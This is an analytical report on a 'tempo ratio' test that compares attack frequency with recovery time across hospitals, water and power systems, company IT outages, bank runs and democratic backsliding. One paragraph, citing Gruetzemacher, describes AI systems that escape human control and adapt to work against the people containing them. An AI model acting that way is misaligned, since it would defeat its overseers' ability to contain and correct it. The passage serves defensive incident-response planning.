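# Attack tempo against recovery time as a test of whether resilience suffices

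## What the test asks and why it is proposed

A society can defend itself against attacks through resilience or interdiction. Resilience is the ability to absorb damage and restore function after an attack has succeeded, for example by using spare transformers and offline backups. Interdiction means stopping attacks at their source or on their way, for example by seizing the attacker's computers, accounts, money or weapons. Most governments do some of both, so the question is whether resilience would be enough where interdiction fails or costs too much.

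One way to judge whether resilience is enough is to compare how fast damaging attacks arrive, or damage spreads, with how fast people can restore the function they want to protect. If the attacks or the damage are faster, resilience is not enough. The comparison works only for harm that repair can undo.

The test matters for AI because much AI policy now relies on recovery. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes, as a final pillar of risk management, work to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to emerging risks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they advocate resilience as "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks". Attackers are also getting faster. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) describes how widely available AI tools let them automate reconnaissance,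 break-ins and whole campaigns, and concludes that defenders should add rapid recovery to prevention, since some breaches will succeed. That conclusion depends on whether recovery can keep up. AI may shorten both repairs and the time between attacks, so repair time must fall at least as fast as the time between attacks.

### A hospital network under repeated attack

Suppose a hospital network needs ten days to rebuild its computers after an attack with ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. During the rebuild, staff work from paper charts, postpone surgery and send some ambulances elsewhere. If attackers get through every thirty days, the disruption is serious, but the network recovers each time, and staff have twenty days before the next attack to catch up on surgery and make fresh backups.

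Suppose attackers now get through every five days, so the second attack lands when the rebuild is half done. If each attack wipes the rebuilt machines along with the rest, staff have to start over every five days. If each attack instead spares the earlier repairs but adds another ten days of work, staff clear only five days of work before the next one. After thirty days, six attacks have created sixty days of work and staff have completed thirty, even though they are as good at repairs as they were before.

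The answer changes if the hospital only needs to keep emergency care running. Emergency care might get its computers back on day three and be able to run for four days on paper charts and a stock of prepared drugs. It would then survive an attack every five days, provided that staff can replenish the stock in the two days before the next attack. The terms below distinguish these cases.

| Term | Meaning | In the hospital case |
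|---|---|---|
| Damaging attack | An attempt that lowers the function under protection; a probe or a break-in without effect does not count | Ransomware that locks patient records, but not a phishing email that a nurse deletes |
| Recovery time (R) | The time from a damaging attack until function is back at the stated level, if no further attack comes | Ten days for full service, three for emergency computers |
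| Attack interval | The average time from one damaging attack to the next on the same function | Thirty days, then five |
| Tempo ratio | Recovery time divided by attack interval; above one, the next blow usually lands before repair ends | For full service, one third, then two |
| Floor | The level of function below which people judge the harm intolerable | Working emergency care |
| Buffer | Stocks or backups that keep a service going for a limited time while the main system is down | Paper charts and prepared drugs, good for four days |
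| Compounding damage | Damage that grows between attacks, by spreading or by destroying the means of repair | Malware that moves on to the backup servers |
| Hardening | Making a target harder to damage, so that fewer attempts succeed | Logins that a stolen password cannot open |

Published recovery times are not all measured from the same point. *Cyber-Resilience Evaluation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) splits an attack into an absorb phase, which lasts until performance reaches its lowest point, and a recovery phase, which lasts from then until performance is back to normal. In this report, recovery time covers both phases, because the time until the next attack is also measured from the start of the attack. Anyone using a published figure therefore has to check whether it includes the absorb phase. If it doesn't, the ratio will be too low.

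### The argument in four premises

1. Resilience protects a function by restoring it between one damaging attack and the next.
2. An adversary chooses when to strike again.
3. If damaging attacks arrive, or damage spreads, faster than repair restores function, function does not return.
4. The remaining defence must then reduce the blows, in number or in force.

Premise 1 defines resilience narrowly, as coping capacity. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) separates coping capacity, the short-term ability to absorb a disruption and recover from it, from adaptive capacity, the longer-term ability to plan for and adjust to future challenges. Someone who uses "resilience" for both can reject the conclusion without disputing any facts.

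Premise 2 is also close to a definition, since an adversary is more or less something that can choose when to attack. How much that choice helps the attacker is an empirical question. For example, an attacker who wants to return in five days may need five months to find another way in.

Premise 3 carries most of the weight. Part of it is arithmetic, as with the hospital's growing pile of work, and Badr and Al Maruf (2025), in *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove an engineering version of it. They model a machine or plant made of linked parts and give it a safety score that must never fall below zero. Normal control keeps the score at or above a margin, c. An attacker who seizes the controls of part *i* can drag the score down at no more than a worst-case rate, r*ᵢ*, and loses those controls after that part's recovery time,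 T*ᵢ*. In a round of attacks that hits each part at most once, the system stays safe if

r₁T₁ + r₂T₂ + … ≤ c.

Repeated rounds require one more condition. After the last part has recovered, at least τ must pass before the next round starts, where τ is the time in which normal control can raise the score back to c. In the table's terms, the floor is zero and the recovery time is the length of a round plus τ. If successive rounds always start at least that far apart, the system never drops below the floor.

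The proof shows that a system can survive attacks that are far enough apart, but not that it must fail under more frequent ones. It also requires a minimum gap between attacks, whereas the tempo ratio uses the average gap. If an attacker strikes twice in a week and then rests for two months, the average gap is long even though the second attack may have come before the system recovered from the first.

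So the rest of premise 3 needs evidence, and some of the evidence counts against it. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, describes volatile organisations that keep functioning even though the next shock typically comes before they have fully recovered from the last. These shocks are mostly things like departing staff and lost project funding, which are very different from wiped servers. Still, the example shows that "function does not return" has to mean that it does not return to a stated level, because an organisation can operate for years below its best while staying above the minimum it needs. Schweitzer also describes the opposite case, a lake that recovers more and more slowly from drought until it can no longer withstand another disturbance.

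Repair can fail without a second attack if the damage spreads. *Resilience Revisited* (2026) reports simulated attacks on a power grid with 39 buses, the junctions where lines meet. After an attack on one solar plant, performance fell by 3.8% and returned to 99.9% of its earlier level within 1.45 seconds. An attack along several routes at once reduced performance by 27.7%. Recovery began, but after about a third of a second the grid collapsed completely. In a slower example from biology, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that cures for engineered pathogens would lag behind the pathogens, which keep multiplying while people work on a cure. This argument has the same form as the test, with the spread of disease in place of repeated attacks.

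Premise 4 follows only if nobody can speed up the repair, which is again an empirical question. "Reduce the blows" also covers more than interdiction. If better logins stopped five of every six attacks that now succeed, the hospital's attack interval would rise from five days to thirty without any action against the attacker. A tempo ratio above one therefore does not by itself justify interdiction.

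### How an adversary differs from a storm

According to *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017), most of the literature on resilience deals with natural and random disturbances. A planner who prepares for storms can estimate their frequency from past records and assume that unfinished repairs won't make the next storm come sooner. Neither is safe with an adversary, who may attack more often than before or strike while repairs are unfinished.

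An adversary can plant malware and delay the damage. The FBI's *Two or More Ransomware Variants Impacting the Same Victims* (2023) describes data-wiping malware that in some 2022 cases lay dormant until a set time and then corrupted data at intervals. Dormant malware may also be in the backups, and a hospital that restores from an infected copy will face another outage when the malware activates. The notice advises organisations to make sure their backup data is not already infected.

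In the same notice, the FBI warns of attackers who used two kinds of ransomware on one victim within ten days, in most cases within 48 hours. The ten days are the FBI's cut-off for counting a pair, and the notice does not give the number of victims, so it shows that attacks can repeat quickly but little about how often they do. A pair of attacks also does not prevent recovery. If the second came two days after the first and undid all the repairs, and no more followed, the hospital would be down for at most twelve days. To keep it down permanently, the attacker has to keep getting in.

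An adversary can also target the repair itself. In December 2015 attackers remotely opened breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. According to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, they then wiped some of the companies' systems, disabled communication devices at substations by corrupting their built-in software, and reportedly scheduled the servers' backup power supplies to disconnect. The US investigators, who worked from interviews and could not independently review the technical evidence, judged that the attackers meant to hinder restoration. A recovery time measured in a storm drill would have been too short for this attack, because the repair equipment still works in a storm drill.

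Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes the same distinction for AI systems that escape human control. An accidental failure stops once people break the links that drive it, while an adversarial system adapts and works against the response. Responders must therefore remove the threat before they relax containment, or they will have to start again. Similarly, if the hospital rebuilds with the intruder still inside, its recovery is not complete for the purposes of the test.

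### Where the test falls in the avoid, defend and remedy scheme

Much discussion of AI resilience goes back to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). It starts from the worry that controls on AI models will weaken as training gets cheaper and more people can build capable systems, and asks what society can do once capabilities have spread. Its chain of events has five links: someone develops an AI capability, it diffuses to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and that harm has a wider impact. Measures that modify capabilities act on the first two links, and adaptation acts on the other three. Avoidance makes harmful use rarer, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the impact when it does.

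For AI-aided attacks on critical infrastructure, their examples of avoidance include international justice agreements and better intrusion detection. Their examples of defence include AI-enhanced cyber defence and information-sharing networks. For remedy, they list compensation schemes, redundant infrastructure and rapid repair plans.

The test applies only to the part of remedy that restores function. Repair plans do this, but compensation may not. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language account of the scheme, gives insurance or compensation as the remedy for people who lose money to AI-written scam emails. Such payments may fully remedy the loss of savings, but they don't help a hospital ward that has lost its patient records, and the tempo ratio doesn't count them. If the ratio is unfavourable, more depends on the earlier links, avoidance and defence. Hardening is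 a form of defence. Interdiction is mostly a form of avoidance, which for Bernardi and colleagues includes cutting off the resources that a harmful act requires.

This report uses "resilience" more narrowly than Bernardi and colleagues, who use it for a society's capacity to adapt, which includes all three kinds of measure. They note that the word has other standard meanings. A hospital that responds to a bad ratio by hardening its logins is showing resilience in their sense, but in the sense used here, it has found that resilience was not enough and has added another kind of measure.

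### Harm that repair cannot undo

Recovery time is defined only for damage that can be repaired. Ten days of work can restore the hospital's computers, but it cannot bring back a patient who died in a diverted ambulance or make leaked psychiatric records secret again. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* gives a similar example, in which a cloud computing platform exposes confidential data and can recover while its users suffer severe damage. A low ratio therefore does not show that resilience suffices against irreversible harm, because a single attack can cause such harm no matter how long it is until the next one.

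For loss of control over AI, Gruetzemacher separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible, and reserves response and recovery plans for the costly ones. Preparation can make an otherwise permanent loss recoverable. With an offline backup, for example, the hospital can restore its records in ten days. But Bernardi and colleagues warn that some risks may do permanent damage if they run unchecked even for a while, and patients will suffer such damage if an outage outlasts the hospital's buffer. An analyst therefore has to identify which effects of an attack can be reversed by repair before timing anything, and apply the test only to those.

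For those effects, the analyst first defines the function and the minimum level it must return to, because recovery time means nothing without that level. The analyst then estimates how often an attacker can damage that function, not counting probes and failed attempts. Recovery time and attack frequency together give the tempo ratio, which the analyst checks against real campaigns, where defenders may have repaired faster or attackers struck less often than the estimates imply. If the ratio is still too high, the next step is to try to lower it with quicker repair, larger buffers and hardening. Before that step, it is too early to ask whether interdiction is the only option left.

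## Choosing what must keep working and timing its repair: power, water and computer systems

The first step in applying the test is to name the function that must keep working. "The water system" is too vague, because a utility can have every pump running and still send out water that isn't fit to drink, or lose half its control room and still keep water flowing. "Drinkable water at the tap for 200,000 people" is specific enough that someone can time its recovery.

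Technical measures can mislead planners about what must keep working. In *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent*, Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021) describe a simulation in which an attack halved a military system's performance but barely affected the mission, as measured by results such as the number of flights flown. They would therefore measure what a system achieves for its users, although they warn that this is harder than counting transactions because a computer can affect a mission through several indirect links. The function that matters may also change with time. An electric heating network can fail for a week in July without much harm, but losing it for one night in January can do serious harm.

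The analyst should next set the floor, the minimum level of service needed, before timing any repairs. Otherwise it is tempting to pick whatever level can be restored in time. For the water utility, the floor might be 40% of normal flow, if that covers drinking, washing and hospitals once factories close and people stop watering their gardens.

### The curve of function over time

Ganin, Massaro and colleagues (2015), in *Operational resilience*, give the function a score between 0 and 1, which they call critical functionality. The stakeholders choose what it measures, for example the share of a network's parts that still work, with more weight for the important ones. On a graph against time, the score drops after an attack, reaches a lowest point and climbs back as repairs proceed. Ganin and colleagues use the lowest point as a measure of robustness and the average height of the curve as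 a measure of resilience:

resilience = (area under the curve from time 0 to T) ÷ (the same area if nothing had gone wrong).

T can be any period the stakeholders care about. Setting it to the mean time between adverse events brings the measure close to the tempo ratio. In simulations of a network with 1,000 parts, Ganin and colleagues knocked out some parts once and varied the repair time. When repair took less than a tenth of T, average function stayed close to 1, even if a part that had lost its supplier had only a 5% chance of switching to another. If T is the attack interval, a repair time of a tenth of T gives a tempo ratio of 0.1. Each run contained only one attack, so the simulations don't show what happens when attacks overlap.

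Ligo and colleagues point out that the area is flawed because it mixes the strength of the attack with the quality of the recovery. Suppose the hospital network has 1,000 computers, its function is the share of them that work, and its staff can rebuild 50 a day. If an attack locks 500, everything works again in ten days, and function averages 0.92 over thirty days. If an attack locks all 1,000, the repair takes twenty days and the average is 0.67. The second score is much worse, even though the staff worked at the same speed both times.

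An average can also hide a breach of the floor. A hospital would average the same 0.67 over a month if it closed completely for ten days and then reopened in full, or if it ran at two thirds of normal throughout. If the floor is one half, only the closure would breach it, for ten days.

Ligo and colleagues suggest plotting function against the attacker's cumulative effort instead of time, so that analysts can compare two systems under equal pressure. They concede that the resulting score has no meaning when nobody attacks, and defenders rarely know how much effort an attacker made. The tempo test also needs the time axis, because patients' waits are measured in days. A more practical remedy is to specify the damage first, as Ganin and colleagues do. They define a class of damage, such as four or five parts losing 40 to 50% of their function, and measure recovery from it regardless of how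 likely it is. Each recovery time can then be reported with the damage it applies to, such as "ten days after losing 500 computers", so that nobody mistakes it for the recovery time after losing all of them.

Under continuing attack the curve may never return to 1. Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience*, work out where it settles instead. Their example is a military supply vehicle whose own defences must fight off malware without outside help. In the simplest version, malware removes a constant fraction M of the remaining function per day, and repair restores a constant fraction B of the missing function. If F is the level of function and 1 is normal, then

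daily change in F = B(1 − F) − MF.

Damage and repair balance when F = B ÷ (M + B), where F is the fraction of function that remains, M is the rate at which malware removes remaining function, and B is the rate at which repair restores missing function. If malware removes 10% of the remaining function a day and repair restores 30% of what is missing, the vehicle settles at 75% of full function. For it to stay at or above a floor of 80%, B would have to be at least four times M.

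This outcome is milder than the hospital's growing backlog because the model assumes that repair speeds up as more things break. That may be realistic for software that resets every faulty part at once, but hospital staff who can rebuild 50 computers a day can't rebuild 100 just because twice as many have failed.

### One firm or a whole sector

The analyst also has to decide whether to measure the function of one firm or of the whole sector. Suppose a sector has 365 firms, attackers damage each of them about once a year, and each needs ten days to recover. Each firm's tempo ratio is ten days divided by 365, or about 0.03. On average ten firms are down at any time, so the sector runs at about 97% of its capacity. Across the sector, an attack succeeds about once a day. Dividing one firm's ten-day recovery by that one-day interval gives a misleading ratio of ten, because it compares the repair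 of one firm with attacks on all of them.

The answer is different if the firms depend on the same service. If all 365 send their payments through one clearing company, the function to protect is clearing, because one successful attack on that company stops payments for every firm.

Shared repair crews are another reason to look at the whole sector. If each recovery takes one crew ten days, one attack a day across the sector keeps ten crews busy. With only eight crews in the country, the queue grows by one firm every five days, and after a hundred days twenty firms are waiting for a crew. Each firm is still attacked once a year and still needs ten days of work, but its recovery time now includes the wait, which depends on how often attackers hit other firms.

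### How much time a buffer buys

Suppose a water utility's tanks hold 24 hours of normal demand. If an attack stops the pumps for 18 hours, water service continues uninterrupted. If the pumps stop for ten days, the taps run dry after the first day and stay dry for nine. The tanks delay the harm, but a hospital that can't operate without water still has to close. Doubling the storage to 48 hours would make no difference in the 18-hour pump outage, and the taps would still be dry for eight days in the ten-day one.

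Buffers also need refilling. After the 18-hour outage the tanks hold six hours of water. If the repaired pumps can deliver 25% more than people use, they add six hours' worth a day and take three days to fill the tanks. If the attacker returns every two days, the tanks hold only 13.5 hours of water when the second attack comes, so the taps are dry for the last 4.5 hours of that outage. From the third attack onwards they are dry for 10.5 hours each time. The utility can keep the taps running indefinitely only if attacks are at least 90 hours apart, which allows 18 hours for repair and 72 for refilling. With attacks every 48 hours, the tempo ratio is therefore 90 ÷ 48, or about 1.9. An analyst who timed only the pump repair would get 18 ÷ 48, or about 0.4, and wrongly conclude that the taps are safe.

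The Iberian blackout gave a real comparison of buffers. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the account by the association of European grid operators, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal failed completely at 12:33 on that day. Portugal's mobile operators then had to run on whatever batteries and generators they had. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used signal data from phones to work out how many customers each operator lost:

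| Operator in Portugal | Highest share of customers without service | How the loss developed |
|---|---|---|
| MEO | Just over 16% | Widespread, deep battery reserves delayed and flattened it |
| NOS | Nearly 30% | It peaked early and stayed there until power returned |
| Vodafone | Almost 70% | It rose in steps as groups of sites ran out of battery |
| DIGI | More than 90% | Nearly all of it came within four hours |

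Vodafone's steps are what we would expect from the water example. Sites with four-hour batteries, for instance, all failed at about the same time, and the batteries made no difference to anyone who needed a phone in the fifth hour. Many of DIGI's customers were without service for more than a day and still had none when the power returned. Kehoe suspects a failure in the core of the network, the central equipment that all sites depend on.

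TelecomLead's *Power supply now the decisive battleground for mobile network resilience* reports that in Spain's April 2025 blackout, small mobile sites began to fail within half an hour and larger ones followed when their four-to-six-hour batteries ran out. Spain now plans to require mobile operators to maintain service for at least four hours in a blackout, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Spain To Require Carriers To Keep Mobile Networks Live During Power Outages*. Four hours would have been too short for most places in the 2025 blackout. Four and a half hours after it began, the Spanish grid operator could announce only that power was back in parts of ten regions.

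Hospitals, water utilities and telephone networks can extend their buffers with diesel generators. The International Energy Agency's *Energy System Resilience* (2026) recommends legal minimum stocks of fuel for these generators. An analyst should check whether several services are relying on the same fuel depot. If a hospital and a water utility each plan to draw five days of fuel from the same tank, neither can count on a five-day buffer when the tank holds only enough for one of them.

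### Restarting a grid and replacing its transformers

Once the function, floor and buffers are clear, the analyst can time the repair. How long a blackout lasts depends mainly on whether the equipment survives it. ENTSO-E found that several technical problems combined to cause the Iberian blackout, making voltage rise quickly and generators disconnect one after another. The collapse took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, and cut off all demand in Spain (25,638 megawatts) and Portugal (5,900 megawatts).

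Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, began the restart almost at once, re-energising its first substation at 12:43 through the connection with France. By about 17:00 it had restored power to parts of ten regions, and an hour later to parts of Madrid and three more regions. By 04:00 the next morning all its transmission substations were live, and by 07:00 it was meeting 99.95% of demand. The operators relied on hydroelectric plants and help from France and Morocco, according to a summary of their first statements by FAU (2025), a German university.

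Recovery in Spain took ten minutes, four and a half hours, fifteen and a half hours or eighteen and a half hours, depending on the level an analyst chooses. Even the longest of these is short. The blackout almost certainly destroyed no essential grid equipment, since every transmission substation was live again within sixteen hours, and nobody was working against the restart. Engineers would probably need longer if their control computers had been wiped, as in the Ukrainian attack of 2015, or if no neighbouring grid had power to spare.

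Large transformers take years to replace. They change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances and then enter local networks. ARPA-E (2026), a US government agency that funds energy research, explains that manufacturers can't keep large transformers in stock because they make only about 1.3 units of each design on average. It adds that few manufacturers have factories in the United States, and that the biggest units weigh around 400 tons, which makes them hard to move. Many large transformers also stand in isolated and unprotected places.

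NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft by a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, puts the wait for a new transformer at two to four years, up from months as recently as 2020. One American factory quoted five years. The draft cites waits of 80 to 210 weeks for large transformers. The IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025), drawing on an industry survey, reports waits of up to four years for large units and says average waits have almost doubled since 2021.

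Some later figures are lower. *Making the connection* (2025), from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, puts the average wait for power transformers at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, ten weeks less than before. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* reports waits of more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 months for the largest, and forecasts substantial new factory capacity in 2026. Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*, a summary of Rystad's findings, says constraints may already have peaked in some regions and for some product types. The sources cover different sizes and countries, so a reasonable working range is two to four years for a large transformer and somewhat more than a year for an ordinary one.

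These are waiting times for equipment, and the function itself may take more or less time to recover. It may take longer because the equipment may still have to be transported to the site, installed and tested after delivery. It may take less time because operators can often reroute power around a lost transformer or install a spare. IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s wartime grid offers ten lessons in energy resilience, IEA says* reports that Ukraine's repair teams have used modular parts to restore substations within days. Spares are a buffer that can run out. A region with three compatible spares might recover from the loss of three transformers in weeks, while a fourth loss could leave some customers waiting for years. Analysts should therefore state how many losses they assumed when estimating a recovery time.

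### How long companies took to restore their computers

On 27 June 2017 the shipping company Maersk was hit by NotPetya, malware that destroyed data while posing as ransomware. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. He said shipping volume fell by only about 20% during that time, because people handled the rest by hand. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that some staff worked for close to two months to rebuild the company's software. The malware had wiped every copy but one of the database that controls who may use which part of Maersk's network. The remaining copy, in Ghana, survived by luck because a power cut had taken its server offline.

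Change Healthcare carries prescriptions, claims and payments between American pharmacies, doctors and insurers, much like the clearing company in the example above. After a ransomware attack on 21 February 2024, its owner, UnitedHealth, disconnected Change's systems. Pharmacies could send claims electronically again by 7 March, and UnitedHealth began to reconnect the medical claims network on 18 March. UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress at the start of May that payment processing had reached about 86% of its earlier level. The company did not report the clearing service as fully restored until November. Meanwhile, it advanced billions of dollars to doctors and hospitals so that they had cash while their claims were delayed.

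After an attack, the British retailer Marks and Spencer stopped taking online orders on 25 April 2025 but kept its shops open. It resumed some home deliveries of clothing on 10 June, after 46 days, and collection from shops on 11 August, after 108 days. Jaguar Land Rover shut down its systems and stopped making cars at the start of September 2025. It restarted production in stages from 8 October, about five weeks after the shutdown, and was back at normal levels by mid-November, after about eleven weeks.

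In all four cases, restoring full service took at least about twice as long as restoring partial service, and at Change Healthcare it took many times as long. Part of the reason may be that staff can restart a machine faster than they can check that it is trustworthy. Ganin and colleagues make this point about web servers, which can be running again soon after an attack while staff still have to check the databases behind them for corrupted data.

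In three of the cases the company itself disconnected systems or suspended the service. That time still counts towards recovery because customers lose the function. The four companies are also not typical victims. They made the news because their outages were severe, so their recovery times are longer than most, but they could afford more outside help than a small hospital or a town's water utility.

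### Why a median misleads

An analyst who uses the median of many past recovery times, the time within which half of the recoveries were complete, can miss how much longer the rest took. In *Non-Stationary Random Process for Large-Scale Failure and Recovery of Power Distributions*, Wei, Ji and colleagues (2012) studied 463 failures in one utility's local power network during Hurricane Ike in 2008. Crews finished 47% of the repairs within 13 hours, but many of the rest took much longer.

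The split is sharpest for failures that began in the hours just before landfall. Wei and colleagues fitted a curve to these failures that puts 45% of the repairs in a slow group, which typically took about a week. The curve implies a median repair time of roughly 21 hours and a mean of just over three days. Someone who planned for the median would expect power back the next day, when nearly half of the repairs would typically still need most of a week.

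A utility's repair times from quiet periods will also probably underestimate how long it takes to recover from a large attack. Crews repaired 56% of the failures from the twelve hours before the hurricane began to cause widespread damage within 13 hours, but only 29% of those from one of the later periods that quickly. Wei and colleagues conclude that recovery time depends on when a failure happens.

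A function that needs several things at once recovers only when the slowest of them does. Suppose emergency care needs five computer systems, and each has a 90% chance of being back within ten days. If the systems recover independently, the chance that all five are back by then is only 59%. The hospital has to plan around the slowest of the five, because the median recovery time for a single system would understate the delay.

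Utilities also have to queue for spare parts. If a factory can deliver one transformer a month, a utility that needs one waits a month, but if twelve utilities order on the same day, the last waits a year. The queue may already be long before any attack. A Johns Hopkins study from November 2026 projects that US supplies of transformers and other grid equipment will fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages possible by 2030 (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). Yury Dvorkin, the study's lead author, says that utilities have to outbid other buyers, including data centre developers who pay extra for speed. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that data centres could account for up to two thirds of the gap and that a trade disruption would raise the transformer shortfall to 25%. An attack on many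 substations at once would add a surge of urgent orders, so the victims would probably wait longer than buyers do today, unless governments gave them priority.

It is safer to record a range, such as the times by which half and nine tenths of the repairs are complete, and to note whether the figures come from isolated failures or from a disaster that hit many places at once.

### Which clock to use

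When to count recovery as complete depends on the harm. If the aim is to keep service above a floor, recovery is complete when service is back at the floor, even if much else is still broken. For Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers, who lose income for every car the company doesn't build, the time to full production is more relevant. Where a buffer carries the function through each outage, as with the water tanks, recovery isn't complete until the buffer is full again. A hospital may need more than one of these measures. It can use the time to the floor for emergency care, the time to full service for postponed surgery, and the time to full stocks for drugs and generator fuel.

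Few published recovery times include the time needed to refill stocks, so an analyst will usually have to add it. The table gives the level restored in each case. Times are measured from when service stopped, unless a row gives a different starting point.

| Case | Level restored | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 blackout | First transmission substation live | 10 minutes | Red Eléctrica |
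| Spain, 2025 blackout | Power in parts of ten regions | About 4.5 hours | Red Eléctrica |
| Spain, 2025 blackout | 99.95% of demand | About 18.5 hours | Red Eléctrica |
| Portugal, 2025 blackout | Restoration of the power system | 12 hours | Digital Substation |
| Vodafone Portugal, 2025 blackout | Fewer than 5% of customers without signal | About 12.5 hours after the power failed | Kehoe |
| Local power network, Hurricane Ike, 2008 | 47% of individual failures repaired | 13 hours from each failure | Wei and colleagues |
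| Power transformer, average, 2025 | Delivery only | 128 weeks from the order | Wood Mackenzie |
| Large power transformer, 2025 | Delivery only | Up to 4 years from the order | IEA |
| Maersk, 2017 | Servers and PCs reinstalled | 10 days | Snabe, January 2018 |
| Maersk, 2017 | Software rebuilt | Close to 2 months | Greenberg in *Wired*, 2018 |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Electronic pharmacy claims | About 2 weeks | UnitedHealth's statements |
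| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Full clearing service | About 9 months | UnitedHealth's statements |
| Marks and Spencer, 2025 | Some online clothing orders | 46 days | Company statements |
| Marks and Spencer, 2025 | Collection of online orders from shops | 108 days | Company statements |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | First stage of production | About 5 weeks | Company statements |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Normal production | About 11 weeks | Company statements |

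## Timing the recovery of institutions and public trust

After a blackout, engineers can say when a substation is live again. The recovery of a country's trust in its banks or elections is harder to time, but an analyst can do it by replacing trust with something measurable. For a bank, this might be the deposits it holds; for a court, the cases it decides each month; for a vaccination programme, the share of children it reaches; and for an election, whether the losing side accepts the votes as valid.

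Whether resilience appears to suffice can depend entirely on whether one times the recovery of institutions or of public trust. Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's 2022 presidential election, and his successor took office on schedule, so the transfer of power was not interrupted. But many people did not accept the result. A week after the inauguration, Bolsonaro's supporters attacked government buildings, and two years later many Brazilians still believed his false claims of a rigged vote, as Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) report in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*.

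### How fast banks fail and how slowly incomes return

On Thursday 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve later told the Senate that the bank had expected another $100 billion to leave the next day, according to Coinspeaker's *SVB Customers Tried to Withdraw All of Bank's Deposits in Final Days*. A fact sheet from the House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2023) puts the bank's deposits at about $175 billion at the end of 2022. About a quarter of that left in one day, and the expected withdrawals would have brought the two-day total to about four fifths. Roughly $151 billion of the deposits was uninsured, so most customers with large balances had good reason to withdraw before others did.

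Regulators closed the bank on Friday. On Sunday the authorities promised that all depositors could get their money by Monday, as Bankrate reports, so access to deposits took about three days to recover. The bank never recovered. The Federal Reserve also offered emergency loans to other banks, which had borrowed about $74 billion by 19 April, according to GAO (2023), the audit office of the US Congress. These loans were a buffer against the run spreading, but Signature Bank had already failed that weekend.

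The authorities stopped the run by shutting the bank, not by repairing it faster than customers could empty it. They then had a weekend to decide what to do, and would have had much less time if the run had peaked on a Monday.

Reinhart and Rogoff (2014), in *Recovery from Financial Crises*, measured how long real income per person took to regain its earlier level after 100 systemic banking crises. The mean was about eight years and the median about six and a half. In 45% of cases, income began to recover and then fell again (a double dip), so a few years of growth after a crisis don't show that recovery is nearly complete.

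Christina and David Romer reached a milder conclusion from data on 24 OECD countries between 1967 and 2007. In a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, they find that the fall in output after a financial crisis varies widely, but is moderate on average and often temporary. They attribute much of the variation to how severe and persistent the financial distress was. Both results can be right, because Reinhart and Rogoff's sample goes back to 1857 and includes only systemic crises. An analyst can use six and a half to eight years as the recovery time for a systemic crisis, but not for the failure of a single bank whose depositors are repaid within days.

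### How often democracies recover

The best evidence on the recovery of democratic institutions comes from countries that became less democratic and then reversed course. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) looked for such turnarounds in every country since 1900, using the V-Dem Institute's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1. They counted a turnaround when a country's score fell by at least 0.10 and a substantial recovery began within five years of the decline's end.

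Of the 204 declines that had ended by 2022, 98 (48%) turned around. Since the mid-1990s, the share has been 70%. The average turnaround lasted nine years, with 2.9 years of decline, 2.4 at the bottom and 3.7 of recovery. The tempo ratio should use the full nine years, because recovery time is measured from when the damage begins.

However, that average covers only the countries that recovered. Using it for planning would be as misleading as using an average hospital repair time that left out the half of hospitals that never reopened after an attack. Recovery also becomes less likely the longer a decline lasts. A 2025 V-Dem brief finds that no democracy that broke down has regained its earlier level after a decline of more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia, where the outcome was still undecided.

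Countries that do recover often relapse. Bianchi and colleagues checked whether countries that had returned to democracy held their new level for five years. Before 1994, about 82% did. Since then only Mali and Malawi have, and both ceased to be democracies in the sixth year. They put the failure rate since 1994 at nearly 90%. Their case counts and percentages don't quite match, and five of the recoveries ended too recently to judge, but the rate is above 85% on any reading of their numbers.

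Different thresholds explain part of the contrast between these two studies. Nord and colleagues count a country as restored if it ends within 0.10 of its earlier score. The average loss was 0.24, so a country with that loss could regain less than two thirds of it and still qualify. Bianchi and colleagues count a relapse when the score slips by more than 0.05. A country whose score slips slightly can therefore count as restored in the first study and relapsed in the second.

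Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, count a country as recovered only if it fully returns to its original quality of democracy. Of 25 countries that had backslid since 1990, they found four that met this standard, and only Sri Lanka had sustained it for more than five years. Six others had begun to recover and then slid again. By this stricter definition, most of the countries have not completed a recovery that could be timed, although several of the declines and recoveries are recent and may still end well.

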